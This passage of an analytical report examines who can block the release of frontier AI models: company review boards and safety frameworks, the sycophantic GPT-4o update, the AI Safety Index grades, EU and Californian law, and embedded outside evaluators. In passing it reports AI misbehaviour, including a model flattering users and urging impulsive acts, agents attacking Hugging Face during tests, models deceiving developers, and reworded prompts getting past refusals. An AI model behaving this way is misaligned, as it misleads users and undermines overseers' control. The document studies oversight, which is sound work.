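Anthropic has also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release. The promise does not commit Anthropic to wait for the officials' permission.

### Google DeepMind: approval by internal councils

Google DeepMind, whose founders obtained a promise of an ethics board when they sold the company to Google, now relies on internal councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised twice in 2025, defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can't make the model generally available until a corporate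 governance body accepts that argument.

The framework's February 2025 version named several bodies that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability. They included DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.

This procedure defaults to "no", which is the safer option. Council members who did not build the model could count as a second key in the sense used here. But they are the chief executive's colleagues and subordinates. Google also does not normally publish their decisions, so if they refused a launch, outsiders would probably notice only that the product was late.

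The framework is also unclear about what counts as general availability. In March 2025 Google let the public try Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, its usual summary of a model's tests and limits. Google called the release experimental, but an experimental model can be misused as easily as a finished one. The company published a card some weeks later.

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September 2026, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. A council may have demanded this, but companies also limit early access because they are short of computing power or want to find faults before a bigger launch, so the restriction alone is weak evidence that the councils changed the release. The case would be much more informative if Google briefly stated in public who set the limit and what would have to happen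 before it was lifted.

### Meta: one man controls the company

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, sorts models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe. Under the framework, Meta should keep a model at the "high" level inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk, and should stop developing a model that reaches "critical". A group of senior leaders reviews the evidence and can approve the release, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards.

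Meta's framework has fairly strict instructions, but the people who apply them work for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and chairman. His special shares give him about 61% of the votes, so he could replace leaders who refused a launch and any directors who supported them. Meta's Oversight Board has no say over AI models.

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a model in its Muse series because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was responding to other chief executives' calls to slow the industry down, and implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary.

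Zuckerberg may well have delayed Muse for the reason he gave. He has enough control over Meta to stop a launch faster than any committee could, and he doesn't have to justify the lost sales to anyone who could dismiss him. But he was using the delay to argue that companies can be left to restrain themselves, which gave him a reason to emphasise safety over other causes. His control would also let him launch a model that all his advisers opposed.

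### Microsoft: a review by executives

Microsoft has had more practice than most companies at reviewing dangerous models, partly through the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft skipped that board's review in India. It now also develops its own models. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, covers help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and highly autonomous AI.

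At Microsoft, staff test a model before and after they add safeguards, then write a recommendation for the executives in charge of the company's AI governance. To recommend deployment, staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. The executives or their delegates make the final decision.

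These executives do not have to be on the team that built the model, so their approval can work as a second key inside the company. Microsoft's internal auditors and its board also have a general role in checking that the company follows its rules. But the framework allows the executives to delegate the decision, and an outsider may not be able to find out who made it.

Microsoft's framework says that if the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Anthropic once made the same promise but has dropped it. The promise has been easier for Microsoft to keep than it might have been for Anthropic, because for years Microsoft got its most capable models from OpenAI, and its own models have usually been further from the thresholds. Microsoft would face a much harder choice if it had to pause a leading model of its own while its rivals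 kept selling theirs.

### xAI: a launch without a safety report

Musk founded xAI in 2023. Altman had proposed him in 2015 as one of the first two members of OpenAI's Safety Board. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI later became part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

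xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card or any similar report on its safety tests. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised the company's approach to safety. Both worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check, because the report was either public or it was not.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded to the charge that the company had done no testing by saying it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He did not publish the results, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the tests were any good or what xAI would have done if Grok 4 had failed them.

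xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after launching the model. It published the finished version of its Risk Management Framework the same day, about three months after its own deadline. Researchers and customers can still use a model card published after launch, but the company can't use it to decide whether to release the model.

The framework sets some unusually exact limits. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous requests about subjects such as biological weapons. Anyone with the test and access to the model could check whether it meets that limit, which is harder to do with Anthropic's "strong argument". However, a model might pass by refusing the test questions and still answer more cleverly worded versions of them.

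The framework also gives named staff responsibility for particular risks. It does not appear to require any particular person or body to approve a launch, which leaves the decision with Musk or whoever he trusts to make it. Altman's 2015 plan would at least have given Musk a colleague to consult. Musk could still decide to hold back a dangerous model, and he has warned about the dangers of AI for longer than most of his rivals.

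### Who outside management has a binding say?

Of these five companies, only Anthropic gives people outside management a written right to refuse a release, and that right applies only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. Google DeepMind and Microsoft require a second approval from inside the company. At Meta, the decision belongs to senior leaders who answer to a controlling shareholder. xAI's framework does not clearly assign the decision to anyone.

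OpenAI has a stronger control over releases than Anthropic because its Safety and Security Committee can halt any release, whatever management argues. But OpenAI's arrangement is less independent, since most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company. A developer that gave the committee's power to people as independent as the trustees would come closer to a real second key than any of these companies has.

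Most of the known cautious decisions were voluntary. Executives chose stricter safeguards for Opus 4, restricted access to Mythos Preview and, by Zuckerberg's account, delayed Muse. They could have reversed any of these decisions the following week. Anthropic could not reverse the suspension of Fable 5, because the government had ordered it.

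## Do review boards change what gets released?

Reviews at AI developers have added safeguards and may have delayed some launches by weeks. But there is no confirmed public case of a safety board permanently blocking a model that management wanted to release. This may be because boards have little power, or because they use their power out of public view.

### Why the evidence is poor

If a board blocks a model's release, the developer may never announce the model, publish a system card for it or give it a public name. Most of the cases outsiders can study are therefore models that were released, which makes boards look weaker than they may be.

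Public announcements probably overstate how often safety concerns delay releases. A company that announces it is holding back a model as too dangerous looks responsible and advertises the model. It has less reason to announce a delay caused by the model's poor answers or by lawyers' worries about the training data.

Several problems can also delay a launch at the same time. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety board asks for tests that will take until 15 June, but the servers won't be ready until 25 June. The company launches on 25 June and truthfully says that it used the extra time for safety tests. The board's request did not change the date, although the tests may have persuaded staff to add a filter.

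Nobody can repeat a launch without the review board to see what would have happened. Comparing companies doesn't solve this, because a company that sets up a strong board may have been more cautious to begin with.

Developers could provide better evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to publish a register of their decisions, and argue that it would give competitors information about governance rather than capabilities. If the register included planned and actual dates and the reasons for any change, outsiders could check some of the claims that companies now make without proof.

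Until then, four questions help in judging a case:

1. **Was review required?** A company can skip a voluntary review when it becomes inconvenient.
2. **Who decided?** A chief executive who delays a launch shows caution, but not that a board has power.
3. **What changed in the product or the date?** A review that changed neither may have confirmed that the model was safe, or may have been a formality.
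4. **Would management have done it anyway?** If so, the board added little, even if it formally made the decision.

### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model and withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. The company said then that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

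OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and the full model came out nearly nine months after the announcement. OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers on possible misuse and to build a tool for detecting the model's writing. No known rule required a review, and OpenAI described the staged release as its own experiment. The case shows that a developer can choose to hold back a model without a second key.

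Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August 2019 two computer-science graduates published their own model of about the same size, so withholding OpenAI's model no longer offered much protection. OpenAI's caution may still have been reasonable in February, when it knew less about how people would use such a model and could not have recalled the weights once it released them.

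### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The safety framework OpenAI had published the previous December required it to test such a model for catastrophic risks. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed these tests into one week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

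OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of its preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been tight, and that the company was rethinking its approach.

OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated GPT-4o as medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other tested areas. The framework allowed the company to release a model with a medium rating, so by OpenAI's own assessment, a longer review would probably have led to the same decision. But staff would have had very little time to fix a serious problem if they had found one.

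Management controlled the date of the May launch, and the Safety and Security Committee was formed about two weeks later. No public evidence shows that the review changed the launch.

In June OpenAI postponed a limited test of GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month. The company said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and preparing its servers for millions of users. Either task might have caused the delay, so it is unclear from the announcement how much of it was for safety.

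### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed review.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

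The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off but did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy.

The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its account, the company does not identify the person or group that decided, or mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

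The rollout started on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin". OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, which included a change to its launch rules. Its safety tests could already block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company promised to also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the statistics looked good.

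The review was changed because it failed to stop the update. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the kind of behaviour the 2025 promise was meant to cover, although no public evidence connects that decision to the promise.

### The delayed open-weight model

On 11 July 2025 Altman said OpenAI would postpone an open-weight model it had planned to release the following week. He said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that it could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

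OpenAI's framework required a safety assessment. Staff trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what an attacker could do with the weights. According to OpenAI, even this version did not reach the High threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results.

This was more demanding than OpenAI's testing of some closed models. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company said it had not trained GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks in this way, because outsiders would not have the weights. Instead, it tested a version that rarely refused requests.

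It is less clear why the release slipped in July. Altman had already postponed it in June, citing an unexpected research result rather than safety. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day of the July announcement, and this may have given OpenAI a reason to improve its own model. The published tests show that OpenAI did substantial safety work, but not that this work caused the whole delay.

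Altman announced the delay, and no public account attributes it to a board. The delay might be one of the two formal delays that Kolter later described.

### What do the safety scores measure?

The latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers nine developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents, news reports and survey answers up to 3 June. It organised these into 37 indicators across six areas, such as risk assessment and governance.

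Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F. Not all of them graded every area, and each chose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged their grades by area, then averaged the areas into an overall score, with an A worth 4.0 and a C worth 2.0. Safety frameworks and governance are the areas in the table most directly relevant to release controls.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
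|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers criticised several weaknesses that would stop a board from acting as a second key. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. They also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause.

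OpenAI said in its survey answers that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. Even if those tests had led a board to stop the public launch, many employees would already have been using the model.

The grades are weak evidence about whether boards change releases, because no indicator counts launches that a board stopped or altered. A company with detailed policies can score well even if nobody has used them to refuse a launch. The institute also can't verify what companies report, and only five of the nine answered its survey. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment a few weeks before agents in OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face. However, the reviewers had warned that companies were neglecting internal risks.

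The institute's own views also affect the scores. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain's report criticising OpenAI. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, which may make some measures a poor fit but would not prevent it from publishing a safety framework.

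### Do developers keep their commitments?

Other studies have examined whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to score how well companies had kept promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each scored at least 60%.

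OpenAI could score 83% in the study and still get a C in the AI Safety Index because a company can keep modest promises and still have inadequate safety practices. The study found that many promises were vague and that the government had not set up a system to check them. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little or that it published little about what it did.

In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt safety frameworks that set limits on dangerous models. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said in a February 2025 press release that most of them had not fully kept that promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), which reproduces the release, names Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short. A company could fall short by having no framework or by leaving out one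 element, so the count doesn't show how serious the failures were.

A published safety framework doesn't show whether a review board changes what gets released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study argues that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends paying outsiders to check.

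In the AI Safety Index survey, OpenAI described the implementation of its framework as "in progress", Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind claimed full implementation. The differences may partly reflect how strictly each company interpreted the question. Google DeepMind also disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, without mentioning them in the model card summary. Such changes are often harmless, but they mean reviewers approved a slightly different model from the one the public got.

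A board's review also becomes easier to pass when the company weakens the rules the board applies. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Of the traced changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. In their own explanations, companies did not clearly identify 64% of all material changes, and they did not mention 30% at all. Changes that weakened commitments were less likely to be clearly identified than changes that strengthened them, with 70% and 52% respectively not clearly identified.

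These figures warrant caution for several reasons. AI models did most of the coding, and Zhu, who designed the coding rules, was the only human who checked their work. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weaker, which raises the 75% figure. Anthropic, one of the companies in the sample, made the Claude model used for the first round of coding. Repeated runs gave similar results, but they could have repeated the same mistakes.

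The study measures changes in written promises, not conduct. A company may continue a practice after removing the promise, or keep the promise and ignore it. Still, if a developer deletes a required test from its framework, a board that checks compliance with the framework has less reason to ask for that test.

### Do boards work mainly by deterrence?

A board could improve releases without rejecting any. If staff know the board will ask how easily users can bypass a filter, they have a reason to test the filter and fix any weaknesses before the review. The board would then have little to reject.

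If this explanation is right, staff will prepare most carefully for the dangers that reviewers can use to block a launch. The sycophancy update fits this fairly well. OpenAI had tests for malicious misuse that could block a launch, but it had no launch test for flattery, which was the problem in this case. After the company decided that model behaviour could also block a launch, it began adding sycophancy tests to its process.

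The evidence is weaker than it looks, because outsiders hear mostly about problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's staff might also have cared enough about misuse to create the misuse tests without expecting a board to ask about it. Comparing similar launches with and without a required review would give better evidence, but companies don't publish enough information to do that.

Deterrence also depends on staff expecting a real review. GPT-4o's testers had a week before a fixed launch date, so they had little reason to expect a bad result to cause a long delay. Microsoft had even less to fear when it tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and it faced no known penalty.

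The prospect of review can also make companies less careful. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. A review board could have the same effect. A manager who expects one bad test result to stop a launch may order fewer tests, or spend time improving the report rather than the model.

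A board that never refuses a launch could be powerless, or staff could be fixing problems before the review because they expect the board to refuse otherwise. A company could test this by saving the launch plan before staff prepare for the review and comparing it with the released product. Many serious fixes would support the second explanation, especially if staff said they made them because they expected a refusal.

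### Does competition set the date?

Another explanation is that competition largely determines when a company launches, while reviewers influence the filters, who gets access and which features come later. If so, boards will rarely delay a launch for long when a rival is close, but will often add conditions.

In three launches, the company limited what users could do instead of keeping the model off the market. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's conference but held back the voice feature. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on hacking.

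GPT-2's nine-month delay also fits this pattern, because OpenAI had no close commercial rival for the model and faced little pressure to sell it. Claude Mythos Preview is a less clear case, because Anthropic probably gave up sales but still let selected organisations use the model straight away.

A company can't recall an open-weight model, so reviewers who want more safety work have to ask for it before the launch. This may explain why OpenAI postponed gpt-oss while competitors were publishing open models of their own, though the delay was only three weeks.

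OpenAI's framework makes some safeguards depend on what rivals do. The AI Safety Index reviewers worry that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, because each company can point to a less careful competitor. A board might then lose influence over the safeguards as well as the release date.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against a simple version of this explanation. No matter who made it, the decision suggests that a serious safety problem can outweigh the pressure to release, even in a very competitive market.

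## Could someone outside the company hold the second key?

In the United States and the European Union, an AI developer can release a model without any outsider's approval. Outsiders have gained some influence since 2025, mostly the right to see evidence or the power to act once a model is on sale. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a government security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.

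An outsider holds a second key only if they can stop a release. Reading the company's test results or testing the model directly doesn't give them that power. Neither does certifying the model, which means judging it against a standard and publishing a conclusion that customers, courts or regulators can rely on. Certification would come close if a law forbade the release of uncertified models, but no American or EU law does this for AI models in general.

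| Arrangement | Strongest outside role | Before a release | After a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Stopping | Developers notify the European Commission of their largest models | The Commission can test, restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Seeing | The public can read the developer's safety framework | The state receives incident reports and can seek penalties |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certifying | A developer may choose to have an audit | A court can take the audit into account |
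| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Seeing | The public can read the framework | The state receives incident reports and can seek penalties |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Certifying | No audit tied to a launch | Annual audits from 2028 |
| British and American government testing | Seeing | Officials test some models by agreement | Officials may publish results |
| Embedded evaluators | Certifying, informally | Outsiders work inside the company | They publish reports |
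| White House accord | Certifying, if companies carry it out | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no power over launches | The same |

OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are a further outside check, but they protect the powers of the company's own safety committee.

### Europe can recall a model

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train one, the law presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

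The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and have experts test a model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

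The Commission can therefore stop a model over the company's objections, but a launch goes ahead unless the Commission steps in. It may know about a large model before the public does, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before launching. A recall also comes too late once a model's weights are public, and the company could keep selling the model outside the EU.

Developers can show they meet their duties by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

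The code requires developers to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. A developer first defines the level of each risk it will accept, for example by describing an ability the model must not have. It adds a safety margin because tests can miss things. It then compares the test results with these criteria and may go ahead only if every risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and assess the risks again.

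The default at this step is "no", for development as well as release. But the developer writes the criteria and decides whether it has met them. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to follow the code, and management still makes the decision. The Commission receives a report on each model at about the time of launch, so officials will usually be challenging a decision the company has already carried out.

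### State laws and the lost ban

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), these are incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause losses above $1 billion through theft or damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

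SB 53 could make a company's own second key legally enforceable. If a framework required a committee's approval before every launch, a company that skipped the committee would break the law as well as its own policy. But the law doesn't require frameworks to include such a rule, and a company can remove one if it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York nearly went further with the RAISE Act, which originally forbade a developer to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 relies on published frameworks and incident reports, much like California's law.

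California's legislature had passed a similar ban in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

Neither ban would have given an outsider the second key. The developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and a court would have reviewed that decision only if the state sued. But an employee who wanted to stop a launch could have warned the chief executive that it might be illegal, and that warning is harder to dismiss than one about breaking company policy.

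### Auditors without a veto

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. A yearly audit can expose a developer that ignores its own rules, but it doesn't delay any particular launch. A developer that released a major model every two months would make about six launches between audits.

California has regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no developer needs an audit to deploy a model.

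The two laws address some conflicts of interest, though the company still chooses its auditor. A designated auditor can accept payment from the company it assesses, but the amount can't depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and, starting in 2029, bars unregistered ones. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited activity at the company in the past 12 months.

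SB 813 originally gave certification much more legal weight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May the bill offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

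Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but victims would have borne the harm from a certifier's mistakes. The final law is fairer to victims but gives developers less reason to seek it.

In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom moved up the deadlines for the two laws and asked experts to recommend stricter options. He published their recommendations on 18 November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that they include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The experts also want the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design its successors without human input.

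The shutdown power, or "kill switch", would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would be closer to the EU's recall power than to a second key, since the state would act after a problem appeared. The limit on AI-designed AI could apply much earlier, because officials could restrict development before the model existed.

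The testing proposal would become a second key only if it barred the release of any model that failed, which is unclear from the published summaries. None of it is law, though California's legislators could introduce bills when they returned on 7 December 2026.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. They can use knowledge that companies may lack, such as classified information about weapons.

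In 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most tests. This weakness was common among models at the time, so it was not necessarily a reason to block the release. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their joint report on 19 November. The testers could not have blocked the release even if they had found something worse.

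Outside testers' findings can still influence a company. OpenAI says that outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions. These assessments are advice, in the sense used for safety boards, and they have the most influence when the company expects the testers to publish.

The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 using export controls, not a power held by its testing centre. American officials can therefore stop some models in an emergency, but they have no routine procedure for deciding whether a model should launch.

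### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model during training and internal use instead of testing a finished version shortly before launch.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues for this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the answer, but the attack did happen during OpenAI's internal tests.

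Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might do careful work, but a harsh report could damage its other business with Anthropic.

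On 15 October Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, much wider access to its models. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of how Anthropic builds its models.

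METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

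OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

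The limits on publication could also hide important findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its report might therefore cover a model already on sale, but not one that OpenAI was preparing to launch.

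Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints about access directly to it. The committee can halt a release, which Transluce cannot, and it has few known sources of information outside the company's staff. This direct reporting may be the most useful part of the arrangement for anyone who wants OpenAI's existing second approvers to do their job well.

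Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. It will study the inner workings of models to help those researchers monitor and correct training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He thinks the four assessments are valuable overall but fall short of what Altman promised.

No outside evaluator working at Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have the power to delay a launch. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Either company could fix this by contract, for instance by agreeing not to release a major model until the evaluators had approved the safety case.

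### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that it calls on them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

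The board committee adds little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had one for safety. It could matter more at Meta or xAI, although Zuckerberg and Musk would still control who sat on those companies' boards.

Two companies have taken visible steps on outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord when it introduces METR's access, and, according to ITPro, OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Both companies had promised embedded evaluators before signing, so the accord may not have caused either step. The other four signatories' actions are less clear.

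### The case for an outside veto

The first argument for an outside key holder is independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Her law provides for independent audits, but supporters of a veto would also let the auditor block a release.

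An evaluator can lose independence even without owning shares or taking a bonus. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them. Newsom's experts suggest the state could assign evaluations to auditors. A government agency with a permanent legal right of access would have even less need to please a developer.

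A law can also put rivals on equal terms, so that no developer loses customers by being the only one to hold back a model. Altman suggested such an arrangement to the US Senate in May 2023, with an agency that would license the most capable AI work and could revoke licences. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous for America's lead.

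Xinhua reports that by September 2026, OpenAI was urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. These could include a licence or be limited to tests and reports, so OpenAI's support for them does not show that it has returned to Altman's 2023 position.

### The comparison with drug approval

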